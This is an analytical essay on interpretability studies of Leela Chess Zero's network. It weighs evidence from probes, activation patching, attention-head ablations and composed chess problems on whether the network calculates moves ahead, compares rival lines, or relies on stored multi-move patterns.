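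Such a pattern includes h4 because the rook has to land there. Erasing the information on h4 would make the network less likely to choose the knight move, even if it had never followed the line to its end. For this reason, p.b. thinks that the 2024 methods cannot distinguish patterns from look-ahead, even in principle. Any network that gets these positions right must have the relevant information somewhere, so the difference is "not whether this information is there but how it got there".

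p.b. uses *calculation* to mean carrying out moves in one's head and evaluating the resulting position. Calculation should also work in unfamiliar positions. Suppose the training games never included a rook mate on h4 that a piece could block. A network that relies on patterns might still compute that the bishop on d2 can reach h6, since that is useful for many purposes, but it would not have learned to lower the score of the knight sacrifice. A network that calculates would reach the rook move, find the bishop's reply, and reject the sacrifice.

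Calculation and pattern recognition would also require the network to represent different things. The rook gives mate on h4 only because the pawn that took the knight has left h7 and opened the h-file. To calculate this, the network would have to represent the later board in some form, with the pawn on g6 and h7 empty. Pattern recognition doesn't require the later board, because a pawn on h7 in front of a king on h8 can be one of the pattern's conditions.

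The 2024 experiments did not look for future board positions inside the network. According to the LessWrong post about the study by Jenner and colleagues, probing for them was the project's first idea. But the result of a simple probe depends heavily on how the experimenter encodes the position it has to predict, and it was unclear what to look for when several futures were plausible.

### A test with composed problems

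p.b. looked for signs of calculation by comparing the policy network's moves with the value network's estimates. The two networks share layers, so if the policy network picks the first move of a mating line because it has calculated the mate, the value network should give a high probability of winning. If the policy network picks the move by pattern recognition, that probability could be moderate or low.

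The test used chess compositions, which are problems that people invent rather than take from games. They differ from the training games, and their first moves are usually hard to guess. p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. After p.b. removed those with made-up rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, 54,424 remained. In many of these, White has an overwhelming advantage and the challenge is to find the *fastest* win, which Leela's training does not reward. So p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten White moves.

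The policy network found the first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. It did better on long mates than on short ones, whereas human solvers and search programs have more trouble as mates get longer. The value network's win probability was around 40% when the policy network solved a mate, regardless of the mate's length, and around 30% when it missed one. A solver who had found a forced mate would be almost certain of winning. When White was too far behind in material, the average win probability fell to zero, even in problems where the policy network had chosen the only winning move.

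p.b. acknowledges that these results do not exclude all look-ahead. The network could rely mostly on pattern recognition, with look-ahead occasionally helping. But p.b. thinks the results do rule out deliberate calculation accounting for a substantial part of the network's success at puzzles.

The comparison between long and short mates is weak evidence for this. p.b. explains that short mates probably have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves in which to be original. If so, the short mates in this collection aren't easier than the long ones. Long mates are also a poor test of the look-ahead that the 2024 study reports. A mate in four takes seven moves, counting both sides, which is about as far ahead as Cruz could detect anything, so the network must be solving mates in eight some other way.

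The win probabilities are harder to explain away. A mate in two takes three moves, and the 2024 probe could usually read the third. If the network reliably followed lines that long to the end, it should have given mates in two higher win probabilities than mates in eight, but it did not. In composed problems, at least, the network often chooses the right move without recognising that the move wins.

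Jenner replied that these problems are probably too hard, and that in many of them the network doesn't really solve the position but finds the first move partly by luck, because the move looks natural. The 2024 study filtered its puzzles to avoid such cases. p.b. had thought of a similar filter, and expected the objection that it would select exactly the problems such networks are bad at.

Jenner's explanation is plausible, and both sets of results can be right for the positions tested. In the 2024 study's Lichess puzzles, interfering with information about the 3rd move lowered the estimated chance of winning. But if Jenner's explanation is correct, the 2024 findings cannot be extended to harder or stranger positions. Jenner called it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead. He objected mainly to the words "ruled out", since p.b.'s problems are a narrow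 selection too.

Sandmann and colleagues collected thousands of more ordinary positions, Lichess puzzles in which the correct move ranks first at some middle layer but not in the final output. In 45.6% of them the principal variation ends in checkmate, and about half of these are mates in two. p.b. describes calculation as giving very high certainty even about unfamiliar mates, so a network that had calculated a mate in two should not then play something else.

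Sandmann and colleagues conclude instead that look-ahead works in these puzzles and that later layers override it. They reject the explanation that shallow rules or chance produced the correct move in the middle layers, partly because the 2024 experiments give similar results on these puzzles. This is a good argument against rules that ignore future moves, but it is less effective against multi-move patterns, which could produce the same results.

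### Which of the 2024 results fit a stock of patterns?

Pattern recognition could easily explain several of the main results. The altered square in the knight puzzle, h6, lies between h4 and the king. A pattern that requires a clear line from h4 to h8 would fail in the altered position, so patching h4 should hurt the knight move. A probe could find h4 because the network marks that square when it recognizes the pattern. The network would also need a connection like the one in L12H12 to carry the information on h4 to the knight move. Pattern recognition could also explain the drop in the win probability, because a mating pattern helps predict the result of the game as well as the move.

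Jenner told Filan that the 3rd move's target square is unlikely to be just "heuristically important", because its effect is so much larger than that of any other square. This counts against the idea that the network follows a vague rule about busy squares. But p.b.'s patterns would also produce a large effect, because in them the square matters as the place where a piece will land. Jenner also said in the interview that it is hard to rule out other explanations for the intervention results. The puzzle filter doesn't settle the question either, because it removes only what the small network can recognise, and Leela's network is almost 300 times as large and can store much more detailed patterns.

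Pattern recognition explains the attention heads less well. If the network had learned each pattern separately, many patterns would not need to share one head. Yet L12H12 does the same job in many puzzles and, as Cruz found, at several distances along the line. The network also uses the same piece-movement heads in many puzzles, which suggests that it has a general way of working out what a piece would do on a square it has not yet reached.

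However, p.b. accepts that the network has general circuits of this sort, such as ones that compute whether a piece can get from one square to another, and argues that the network builds its patterns from them. So the shared heads are evidence against a huge table of memorised positions, but they don't show that the network steps through a line. Cruz describes L12H12 as doing general pattern matching, and says he cannot definitively tell whether the behaviour he observed is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

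### A spectrum between the two

In the comments on the original post, Jenner questioned whether there is a clear boundary between simple patterns and very general algorithms. A network could learn the knight sacrifice for one particular set of squares, or a slightly more general version that also works in mirror image, with the king on a8. It could also learn that the pawn on h7 is effectively pinned to its file, so that g6 is not really protected, and apply this to captures on g6 by other pieces. Further steps like these lead gradually to very general algorithms, and Jenner guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle.

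In p.b.'s view, every step in this series was still pattern recognition, only broader. In calculation, by contrast, a player deliberately goes through the moves in order and can discover things that past experience would not have suggested. Humans do both, and p.b. would play the knight sacrifice instantly in a fast game without calculating it.

The disagreement continued under the later critique, where p.b. proposed that once a network has learned an algorithm, it needs less stored knowledge, so training should begin to discard some of it. This happens in small networks trained on toy tasks, but p.b. doubts that it happened in Leela. Jenner would also put Leela below any such turning point, and expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But Jenner's scale runs from a look-up table to a brute-force tree search without heuristics, and Leela is far from both ends. Jenner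 therefore declined to classify it as either pattern recognition or reasoning, not knowing what that would mean, and preferred to argue for a particular structure inside the network.

Jenner and p.b. disagree less than the title of p.b.'s post suggests, since both think the network relies mostly on patterns. A multi-move pattern could qualify as look-ahead in Jenner's broad sense if it encodes the rook's move to h4 and not just an open file. The remaining factual question is how far the mechanism generalises.

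In an experiment that p.b. proposed, a network would learn to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate. Its training would omit one tactical motif from the forced-mate examples but include it in the best-move examples. A network that calculates could still find the omitted mates by following its own predicted moves, whereas p.b. would expect one that relies on patterns to miss nearly all of them. Jenner expected a network to pass if the motif was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. Jenner's reason for expecting a pass was that the two predictions would share most of their computation, so a pass would not prove that the network had calculated anything.

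Cruz suggests testing the look-ahead mechanisms on positions absent from the training data, or under slightly different rules. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports similar tests on another chess transformer, which learned by imitating moves. The network reliably played legal moves, and often sensible ones, in positions very unlike its training data. It only partly adapted its strategy to Chess960, where the pieces start in a shuffled order, and to Horde, where one side has many pawns. These results fit Jenner's picture of a middle ground, though the study did not test for look-ahead.

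### Several patterns on one board

The objection is more serious when the question is about several lines. Suppose White can sacrifice the knight on g6, or give up the queen to lure a black rook off the back rank and then mate with a rook on e8. Both ideas are familiar, so one pattern would mark h4 and raise the score of the knight move, and another would mark e8 and raise the score of the queen move. A probe could then read both squares, and disturbing either one would lower the score of its first move. The hypothesis that the network encodes several lines predicts the same results, but here the network would not have calculated either line.

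Recognising two patterns need not take more layers than recognising one, because each layer processes all the squares at once. The patterns could also determine the final choice, if training has made one of them a more reliable sign of a win. So finding marked squares on a rejected line is good evidence that the network has information about that line, but not that it has followed the moves to see where they lead.

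A better test would spoil one line in a way that is rare in the training games, for example by adding an oddly placed piece that can block the mate on e8. A network relying on stored patterns would need a separate exception for each such block, or a rule general enough to cover them all. If many unfamiliar blocks lowered the probability of the queen move but not the knight move, the network would be using something much closer to calculation on both lines.

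## Did the 2024 study test rejected lines at all?

Jenner and colleagues did not test rejected lines in the 2024 study. They list among their limitations that they study a single line of play and do not test whether Leela compares several. Their design also leaves untested the weaker claim that the network encodes something about the lines it rejects.

Let A again be the favoured first move and B a rejected one, with A3 and B3 as the third moves on their lines. Under every hypothesis that includes look-ahead, the network encodes A3 and uses it to choose A. An experimenter has to look at B3 to tell these hypotheses apart, and the 2024 study did not identify a B3 in any puzzle.

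### Puzzles with one recorded line

Each Lichess puzzle has one winning move, and the database records only the line that follows from it. A puzzle was included only if Little Demon 2, the small network used as a filter, gave the correct first move a probability of at most 10%, which left at least 90% for other moves. Unless that 90% was spread over many moves, the position contains a wrong move that looks good at first sight. Leela itself had to give the correct move at least 50%, so it could still have given another move 40%. The dataset may therefore contain many rejected lines worth examining, but nobody had labelled them. An experimenter could have labelled them by playing the wrong move on the board and letting Leela continue from there, and could then have looked for the resulting B3 in the activations for the original position.

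Puzzles that Leela fails were an even simpler source of labelled lines, because the principal variation is then itself a rejected line and the database already contains its moves. Jenner and colleagues left these puzzles out, for reasons that changed slightly between versions of the paper. In the June preprint, they wrote that there was no reason to expect the network to represent the best line in a puzzle it fails. In the NeurIPS version, they instead noted that Leela may be representing an incorrect continuation, and that there are many of those but only one correct line.

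This explains why they did not look for the line that misled the network, but they could still have looked for the correct line that it rejected. Sandmann and colleagues later did this with puzzles that the network solves at a middle layer and then gets wrong. Using otherwise the same criteria, they found 8,648 such positions, and the 2024 experiments gave similar results on these puzzles.

The condition on the opponent's reply favours positions with one obvious answer. This makes the 3rd move predictable, which is sensible in a first study, but it filters out positions with several good replies. A search has to consider different replies as well as different first moves, because a move is only as good as its result against the best reply. If Black had two good answers to knight to g6, a network that searches would need a follow-up to each. The study therefore cannot show whether the network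 follows more than one continuation, even after the move it prefers.

### A probe with one right answer

Jenner and colleagues trained their probe only to predict the target square of the 3rd move in the principal variation. Suppose the activations mark h4 for the knight sacrifice and e8 for a rival queen sacrifice. A probe that puts 70% on h4 and 25% on e8 counts as correct, and the accuracy figure doesn't show the 25%. Training would also push the probe to ignore the mark on e8, because any probability it puts there counts as error. One would therefore expect an accuracy of 92% whether or not the activations encode B3. The probe's errors might be more informative, but Jenner and colleagues do not report which squares it chose when it was wrong.

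An experimenter could have used the same probe for a rough test of rejected lines, because it takes the 1st move's target square as an input. The test would be to give it B's target square instead of A's and see whether it returns B3. If it did, that would be good evidence that the network encodes the rejected line. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the probe was trained only with target squares from favoured moves and might have learned to find the most prominent future square on the board, whatever first move it receives.

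Early on, the group planned to probe for future board positions. Jenner notes in the LessWrong post about the study that if several positions were plausible, the network might represent the single most likely one, a probability for each, or a separate future for each possible move. Only the first fits a network that follows one line. The published probe cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it tests for one move in positions chosen to have one clear continuation.

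The results for the attention head L12H12 leave a similar gap. In about 70% of puzzles, its largest weight does not connect the 3rd move's target square to the 1st's, and the study does not report which squares it connects instead. Some of these pairs could belong to rejected lines, or none could. The control experiment, which set the head's other 4,095 weights to zero, did little harm to the correct move, but that doesn't settle the question. If one of those weights carried information from B3 to B, removing it should hurt B and, if anything, help A.

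### Effects on the correct move only

Jenner and colleagues measured the effect of most of their interventions by the change in the log odds of the correct move, which depend on its probability relative to that of all other moves combined. Suppose the correct move, A, has 60%, another move, B, has 30% and the remaining moves have 10%. If an intervention leaves A at 60% but reduces B to 10% and raises the rest to 30%, A's log odds do not change, even though B has lost two thirds of its probability.

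Usually, damage to B would have some effect on A, but a weaker one. If an intervention lowers B's score by 1 before the softmax and changes no other score, B's log odds fall by exactly 1. A rises from 60% to about 74%, and its log odds rise by only 0.64. There is also a limit to how much A can gain. If a and b are the initial probabilities of A and B, removing B altogether raises A's log odds by

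ln[(1 − a)/(1 − a − b)]

If move A has a 60% probability, lowering only a rival move B's logit can raise A's log odds by at most 1.39 when B starts at 30%, and by at most 0.29 when B starts at 10%. B's own log odds can fall without limit. A test for a rejected line should therefore measure the log odds of that line's first move, especially when that move starts with a low probability.

The value network's estimate of winning is no better for finding rejected lines in these puzzles. When A wins and B does not, the position is winning because of A, so losing the information about B's line should hardly affect the estimate. Positions with two winning lines would be more useful. Jenner described an informal trial of that kind to Filan, but the study does not include it.

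### Could the "other squares" have revealed a rival line?

The patching results in layer 10 might seem to be evidence against lookahead along rejected lines. The largest effect of patching any of the 61 "other squares" averages only 0.55, less than a third of the effect of patching A3's square. B3's target square would normally be one of those 61, so if it mattered, we might expect it to have raised that average.

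Let L be A's log odds in the normal run and L(s) its log odds after patching square s. The reduction for that square is

r(s) = L − L(s)

and the baseline takes the largest r(s) in each puzzle before averaging over puzzles. If the information on B3's square supports B, destroying it makes B less likely and A more likely. L(s) is then greater than L, so r(s) is *negative*. Suppose patching e8 gives −0.64 and the strongest of the other 60 squares gives 0.2. The puzzle contributes 0.2 to the average, just as it would if e8 had no effect. However strongly a rival's square supports the rival, a maximum over reductions will miss it.

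This argument depends on the baseline keeping the sign of each effect. With absolute values, the −0.64 would count as 0.64 and be the maximum in this puzzle. Jenner and colleagues first describe the baseline as the "biggest effect" from patching any other square, which could mean either, but then give the result as a mean of "maximum log odds reductions", which suggests signed values. Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, whose implementation is largely based on theirs, indirectly supports this reading. It defines the effect of patching as a signed difference in log odds, and some of its graphs show negative reductions. A signed baseline is therefore more likely, but neither paper explicitly states how the baseline treats negative effects.

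Even absolute values might not have revealed a rival, because patching might not damage B's line as assumed so far. Jenner and colleagues chose each corrupted position to spoil A while changing the move probabilities of the small network, Little Demon 2, as little as possible. A wrong move that Little Demon 2 considers likely in the original position will therefore usually be about as likely in the corrupted one. If the corruption also leaves the rest of B's line intact, patching B3's square will have almost no effect.

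Patching might even strengthen a rival move. Leela gives A less than 10% in the corrupted position, so another move, possibly B, normally has a higher probability there. Activations copied from that run may favour B, which would lower A's log odds. The baseline would include this as a positive reduction.

Cruz found such an effect. In most of the patching graphs, the effect of the "other squares" rises noticeably in the last layer, and the square responsible is usually the target of the move the network chooses in the corrupted position. The policy head uses a move's target square to score it, so a last-layer effect there is expected and isn't evidence of look-ahead along a rival line. But it means that "other squares" is not a neutral baseline, because it can include a rival's squares when patching helps the rival and leave them out when patching hurts it. The figure of 0.55 is still a fair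 comparison for the importance of A3's square, but it puts no upper limit on how much the network encodes about B.

### Neither one line only nor search

A network that encodes only its favoured line and one that encodes several would be expected to produce the same results in these experiments, so the results don't favour either possibility. Some readers have taken the study as evidence that the network searches, and others as evidence that it looks ahead only in a straight line, but neither conclusion follows. In the blog post *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a guide to the study with a shortened version of its title, the author also finds it unclear how far the network considers a single line, or whether and how it rules out others.

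In the LessWrong post, Jenner gives a counterexample to an idea that the case for search often rests on, that following a line is useful only for comparing it with other lines. The network could examine one promising line and, if it turns out badly, choose some "safe" alternative by a rule of thumb, without comparing two futures. It would then have looked ahead along the line it rejected and not the one it played. The 2024 puzzles are unlikely to contain such cases, because the network had to choose a winning move that was hard for the small network to find, and a safe default would rarely be that move.

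The experiments do not show that the network follows only one line. Showing that would require looking for B3 and failing to find it, which they did not do. In the same post, Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, and mentions anecdotal evidence that was harder to turn into systematic experiments than the published results.

A commenter on the post argued more generally that neural networks tend to have more computing power than they need, so one that can look ahead along one line ought to be able to look ahead along several in parallel. This is plausible because an attention head that connects future moves to present ones in many different puzzles might do the same for two lines on one board. But training may not have made use of that capacity, and the commenter asked whether anyone could find evidence of moves "being considered in parallel". To find it, an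 experimenter would need positions where both lines are known, and would have to measure the probability of both first moves.

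## What happens inside when two first moves are almost equally good?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* includes an experiment on positions where Leela's policy network splits most of its probability between two first moves. Cruz worked out a line for each, disturbed the squares on both lines, and measured the log odds of both first moves. He concludes that the network considers several sequences of moves rather than focusing on a single line. His measurements support part of this conclusion, but a network that follows no line would produce some of the same results.

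Cruz calls the two lines branches. Branch A begins with the first move to which the network gives a slightly higher probability, and branch B begins with the other first move. As before, A and B also stand for the first moves, and A3 and B3 for the third moves.

### From four million puzzles to 609

Filan had suggested a similar test to Jenner in 2024. It would use a puzzle with two routes to checkmate, one with a knight and one with a rook, in which the network chooses the knight. If an intervention made the network treat the later knight move as impossible, and the network then took the rook route, this would be a sign of forward planning. Jenner answered that finding many such puzzles automatically isn't trivial. Lichess tags its puzzles, but Jenner thought the tags mostly describe geometric motifs as humans think of them, and doubted that there was a tag for puzzles with two separate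 routes.

Cruz instead used the network's own probabilities to find suitable positions. He started with all 4,062,423 puzzles in the Lichess database and kept those that met every condition in the table.

| Condition | Reason |
|---|---|
| The principal variation has exactly three moves | Longer lines would add more squares to keep track of |
| The principal variation does not end in checkmate | The network behaves differently when a quick mate is a likely option, even if it is not the likeliest |
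| Leela gives each of two first moves at least 30% | The network should be torn between them |
| On each line, Leela gives the 2nd move at least 70%, and then the 3rd move at least 70% | Each line should have one clear continuation |
| One of the two lines is the principal variation | Otherwise the network is not close to solving the puzzle |
| A, B, A3 and B3 all land on different squares | Patching can then separate their effects |
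| The 2nd moves do not land on the squares of the 3rd moves | An effect at A3's or B3's square then cannot come from the opponent's move |
| Little Demon 2, the small network, gives the solution at most 5% and the opponent's reply at least 70% | The puzzle should be hard and the reply obvious |
| At least one small alteration of the position spoils both lines | Patching needs a corrupted position that treats the lines alike |

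The fourth condition provides the label for B3 that the 2024 study lacked, since the network's own continuation after B shows which move to look for. The label is still uncertain in some puzzles, because if each move has only the minimum probability of 70%, the labelled line has a probability of only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. If the network represents a different third move in such a position, patching B3's square will miss it, so imperfect labels probably make the measured effects smaller.

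Only 609 puzzles, about one in 6,700, met all the conditions. This rate is weak evidence of how often the network follows two lines, because most of the conditions exist to make the measurement clean. For example, they exclude a position with two serious candidate moves if both third moves land on the same square, or if the opponent has two reasonable replies.

The two first moves that Cruz describes as about equally good are close only in the probabilities the network gives them. Each Lichess puzzle has a single winning move, and one of the two lines has to be the principal variation, so the other first move is a mistake. The network may give either move the higher probability. In one of the examples that Cruz uses to explain the setup, it gives the mistake a slightly higher probability than the winning move.

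In these positions, the network gives the losing move a probability of 30% or more, which a program that followed both lines correctly to the end would not do. So if the network compares how the two lines end, the comparison hasn't produced a clear choice between the moves. The dataset is therefore suitable for testing whether the network represents two lines, but not well suited to testing whether it can tell which is better.

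### An alteration that spoils both lines

The corrupted positions in the 2024 study had to spoil only the correct first move, so patching could easily miss a rival line that survived the change. Cruz avoids this by applying the 2024 rules to both lines. A and B must both remain legal in the corrupted position, but the network must give each a much lower probability. A single added pawn, missing pawn or displaced piece therefore has to spoil both lines while barely changing Little Demon 2's output.

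In the corrupted run, the network assigns low probability to both A and B. If patching one square's activations from that run makes A more likely, the patch has probably removed support for a competing move rather than added support for A, since the corrupted run contained little support for A.

Selecting puzzles in which one small change spoils both lines biases the sample. The lines must have something in common, perhaps an attack on the same king or on the same badly protected piece, so two unrelated plans on opposite sides of the board would rarely qualify. Many of the 609 puzzles may therefore contain two variations on one idea, which a network could represent more easily than two separate plans.

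### Patching the squares of both lines

Cruz patched each square at each layer and recorded the reduction in log odds for A and for B. Patching the target square of B consistently made A much more likely, and patching the target square of A did the same for B. Patching the target square of B3 often made A more likely, and patching the target square of A3 often made B more likely. His graphs show these gains as negative reductions. The formula in his appendix uses the opposite sign, so readers need to reverse one of the signs when comparing the two.

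Cruz takes the effect of the two first-move squares as a demonstration of "the model's ability to weigh immediate alternatives". But the architecture would produce this effect even in a network that did not weigh alternatives or represent future moves. The policy head uses B's target square to score B, so corrupting the activations there in the late layers will lower B's score, and the softmax then gives part of B's lost probability to A.

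The effect of patching B3's square is more interesting because the policy head does not use that square to score B. If the patch lowers B's score, B must depend on information that earlier layers placed there, as the knight move depended on h4 in the knight puzzle.

Patching B3's square could help A in one other way, by directly lowering the score of some other first move that starts or lands on that square. Suppose A and B have 45% each and all remaining moves together have 10%. Even if the patch removed all the remaining moves, A's log odds would rise by only 0.20, and so would B's. Damage to B would raise A alone, so looking at both first moves together is a good check against this explanation.

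Cruz plots results for only 267 of the 609 puzzles, in four sets of 36, 111, 49 and 71. The rest are presumably missing from the graphs because they are spread over many small sets. Two of the four plotted sets are also below the minimum of 50 puzzles that Cruz uses elsewhere.

Cruz puts the set with 71 puzzles in the main text. Its label, 123425, numbers the target squares in the order they occur. The first three digits describe A's line and the last three B's, so the opponent replies on the same square in both. Neither line contains a capture of the piece that has just moved, which is the situation where future moves had the strongest effects in single lines. Cruz reports that the effects of the rival's squares seem especially pronounced in the sets where the attention head L12H12 responds strongly. He takes the differences between sets as a sign that the network's use of alternative moves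 depends on the type of position, although with samples of this size some of the variation could be noise.

All the effects are also smaller than in puzzles with a single line. Cruz attributes this largely to the network dividing its probability between two branches. That explanation needs some care, because lowering a move's score by 1 always lowers its log odds by 1, whether the move started at 45% or at 90%. The explanation is still right in two respects.

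First, a move that starts with a lower probability has less far to fall. Dropping from 80% to 10% lowers a move's log odds by 3.6, while dropping from 45% to 10% lowers them by only 2.0. If the corrupted position lowers them by no more than 2.0, patching a single square will usually lower them by less.

Second, the altered square matters to both A and B, so the damage to them partly cancels out. If each move starts with a probability of 45% and patching the square lowers both scores by 1, both end at about 38%, and the log odds of each fall by only 0.27. A large disturbance inside the network can therefore look small in the graphs.

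### Why A gains when B loses

Cruz reports as a main result that corrupting the squares of one line often leads the network to choose the other, "as expected for look-ahead behavior". But the same result would be expected even if the network did not compare lines, because the move probabilities must sum to one.

In a hypothetical position, A and B have probabilities of 45% each and the other moves share the remaining 10%. If patching B3's square lowers B's logit (its score before the softmax) by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the new weights are 0.45 for A, 0.45 × e^−1 ≈ 0.166 for B, and 0.10 for the rest. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities in the table.

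| | Before | After B's logit falls by 1 | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 62.9% | +0.73 |
| B | 45% | 23.1% | −1.00 |
| All other moves | 10% | 14.0% | +0.38 |

A's log odds have risen by 0.73, although the network has computed nothing new about A. In general, if A starts with probability a and B with b, lowering B's logit by δ raises A's log odds by

ln[(1 − a)/(1 − a − b + b·e^(−δ))]

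The gain depends heavily on how much probability the other moves have. If A and B both start at 30%, the minimum that Cruz allows, the same damage to B raises A's log odds by only 0.32. If A and B share all the probability, the gain is exactly 1, because A gains all the probability that B loses. Some of the differences between puzzle sets could come from this alone.

A change in the preferred move is no stronger as evidence. If A has 50% and B has 40%, A's logit needs to fall by only ln(50/40) ≈ 0.22 for B to overtake it. Cruz selected these positions because B was already close behind, so almost any damage to A will make the network choose B. The switch to the rook in Filan's imagined puzzle would also be impressive only if the rook move gained more probability than the softmax automatically gives it when the other move's logit falls.

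The test is again whether the proportions between the moves change. In the example, A started out 4.5 times as likely as all the other moves together, and it still is after the patch. If the network had also raised A's own score by 0.5 because B's line had got worse, A would have reached about 74%, with B at 16% and the other moves at 10%. A would then be 7.4 times as likely as the others, and the softmax could not explain that change. Cruz reports the log odds of A and B, but not how either move changes relative to unrelated moves. The calculation would have to be done for each puzzle separately, because the expected gain depends on the two starting probabilities and an average would obscure it.

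The softmax explains why A's probability rises once B's has fallen, but not why B's falls when the experimenter disturbs B3's square, where B's piece would land two moves later. The information on that square must have been supporting B. Since the information on A3's square supports A, both lines appear to matter in these positions, each for its own first move. This contradicts the hypothesis that the network encodes future moves only along its favoured line.

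### Both futures at once, or one in each puzzle?

The graphs show averages over puzzles, which can combine effects that never occur in the same puzzle. Suppose the network represents only A3 in 40 of the main set's 71 puzzles, and only B3 in the other 31. In each case, it might choose the other first move because of a familiar pattern. Patching A3's square would then hurt A on average, and patching B3's square would hurt B on average, even though the network never represented both futures in the same position.

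The shaded bands in Cruz's main graph for two branches show the uncertainty of the average effect, whereas those in most of his patching graphs show how widely the effect varies from puzzle to puzzle. A narrow band in the main graph is therefore compatible with a large effect in half the puzzles and none in the rest.

An experimenter could settle the question with the same data by counting the puzzles in which patching A3's square lowers A and patching B3's square also lowers B. Many puzzles would show both effects if the network represented both lines, whereas a large effect on one line would go with a small effect on the other if it represented only one line at a time. The averages do not rule out a mixture of single lines, but it seems the less natural explanation, because something would have to switch the network from one line to the other in positions that Cruz selected for being nearly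 balanced.

The pattern-recognition objection also remains, and excluding checkmates makes it somewhat stronger. A three-move line that does not end in mate often ends by winning a piece. In a typical knight fork, the knight gives check and attacks the queen, the king moves away, and the knight takes the queen. The 3rd move's target is then the square where the queen already stands. Jenner and colleagues mention forks as an example of a tactic that a network could learn to play purely from how it looks on the board.

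If two forks are available, disturbing either target square could therefore make the network less likely to choose the corresponding fork, even without any look-ahead. The attacked piece normally stands on that square in both the original and the corrupted position, so the patch would have to change something more specific, such as whether another piece protects it, which is still a fact about the present board. Puzzles in which moves A3 and B3 land on empty squares would be a better test, but Cruz does not separate them from the others.

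### What L12H12 carries between the lines

Cruz also cut individual connections in L12H12, the head that often carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's. With two lines, there are four such connections. Two stay within a line, from A3's square to A's and from B3's square to B's. The other two run between lines, from B3's square to A's and from A3's square to B's.

Attention head L12H12 mainly moves information within each line. Cruz finds no significant movement of information between the two lines and concludes that the network processes them independently. L12H12 responds to a pattern in which the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. When both lines contain this pattern, the head seems to do the same job once for each line.

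This fits the patching results. If information about the moves after B reaches only B's own squares, it can change B's score but not A's, and A's probability then rises only through the softmax. It also fits the architecture, since an attention head can move information to A's square and B's square in the same step.

But the absence of crossing is weaker evidence than it looks. L12H12 has most of its effect in mating lines, which Cruz had excluded from the dataset. In the 71-puzzle set, each line lands on three different squares, and for single lines of that type, no head has a strong effect alone. The test therefore uses positions where the head carries rather little information of any kind. Information could also pass between the lines through other heads, or through a square that both lines use.

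The result does not favour either of the two algorithms Jenner sketched for Filan, because L12H12 would carry two separate pieces of information whether the network starts from the first moves or works back from attractive later ones.

### Hand-made positions with two mates

Cruz noticed that L12H12 favours the principal variation even in some puzzles where the network gives another first move a higher probability, especially when the principal variation ends in mate. He therefore looked for positions where both of the network's top moves lead to mate on the 3rd move, after the opponent has captured the piece that moved first. He found none among the four million Lichess puzzles, so he composed some himself.

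He suggests that such positions may be extremely rare, and that the network may never have met one in training. The search does not show that they are rare, because Lichess selects puzzles in which only one move keeps the advantage, and that rule excludes positions with two different forced mates. Such positions could be missing from the database and still be fairly common in games, which are the source of Leela's training data.

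In one of the composed positions, the first and third moves of one mating line land on f7 and g8. Those of the other line land on d7 and c8, which mirror f7 and g8 across the e-file. The network picks neither mate. L12H12 still connects mainly these four squares, but only weakly. After Cruz changed the position to discourage some rook moves, the network preferred the two mating moves, and L12H12 connected these squares much more strongly.

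In these positions, L12H12 connects both g8 with f7 and c8 with d7 in a single pass, so the two futures are present together, which the averages could not show. In the first version, the network represents both futures to some degree but chooses a different move. A few composed positions are not enough to establish how common this is, and the network's failure to find a simple mate suggests that these positions are unusual for it.

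In these positions, unlike in the main dataset, L12H12 also connects the third-move square of one line with the first-move square of the other. Cruz takes this as a sign of "a sophisticated evaluation of multiple winning lines". There are at least two explanations that don't require such sophisticated evaluation.

Both lines attack the same king, so some of the escape squares that determine whether a piece on c8 gives mate also matter for a mate on g8. Information stored on c8 may therefore be useful for judging the sacrifice on f7, even if the network is not comparing the lines. The head may also fail to distinguish the two lines. It seems to attend to squares where something decisive happens later, and when there are two such squares, it may send information about both to every promising first move.

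Cutting the connection from c8 to f7 would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the network uses the connection to compare the lines, a mate on c8 should count against the move to f7, so cutting the connection should make that move more likely. If the head is mixing up the lines, the mate on c8 should wrongly support the move to f7, so cutting the connection should make that move less likely. The test has to measure the score of the move to f7 relative to unrelated moves, because otherwise a change in the rival move's score would affect the result through the softmax.

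Comparisons between these positions and the main dataset also call for caution, because the positions differ from it in several ways at once. They end in mate, both lines win, the opponent captures on the first square, and Cruz composed them by hand. Crossing might depend on any of these features. It might also occur in ordinary positions in proportion to the activity of L12H12, but be too small to notice when that head is barely active.

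### One first move with two mating follow-ups

A line can also branch later. Cruz found ten puzzles in the 2024 dataset where the first two moves are the same but the player can then choose between two checkmates. These puzzles are exceptions to the rule that only one move wins at each turn. In the puzzle where head L12H12 contributes most, information from both mating squares supports the first move, though the head's contribution is fairly small even there.

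These puzzles avoid the problem with the softmax because both futures are reasons for playing the same first move. If information from each future raises that move's score, the increase cannot be a side effect of a rival move losing probability. The example is therefore a clearer sign that two futures can matter at once than most of the results for competing first moves. But it is a single puzzle, chosen from ten because it showed the largest effect.

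It also offers a clue to how the network combines possible futures. Once a search program looking for the best continuation has found that mate on one square wins, a second mate adds nothing to the value of the first move. If the network rates the first move higher because of the second mate, it is adding up reasons for the move rather than picking the best continuation. Adding up reasons makes sense for a network that cannot be certain of either mate, and it is also what one would expect if several patterns each add support for a move.

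### Close rivals and rejected moves

In every puzzle in the main experiment, the network gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. This near-tie makes the experiment practical, because both moves are likely enough for an intervention to change the output visibly. It also limits what the experiment can show about lines that the network rejects.

Cruz selected the positions by the network's final output. A first move that depends on a later move will usually reach 30% only if the network has detected that later move, or a pattern that includes it. Requiring two difficult moves to both reach 30% therefore favours positions where the network has found support for both, and it would be surprising if these positions showed no trace of the second line. In a position where A has 90% and B has 3%, the network may have represented B's line and rated it poorly, or it may have rated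 B poorly in the first few layers without representing any continuation.

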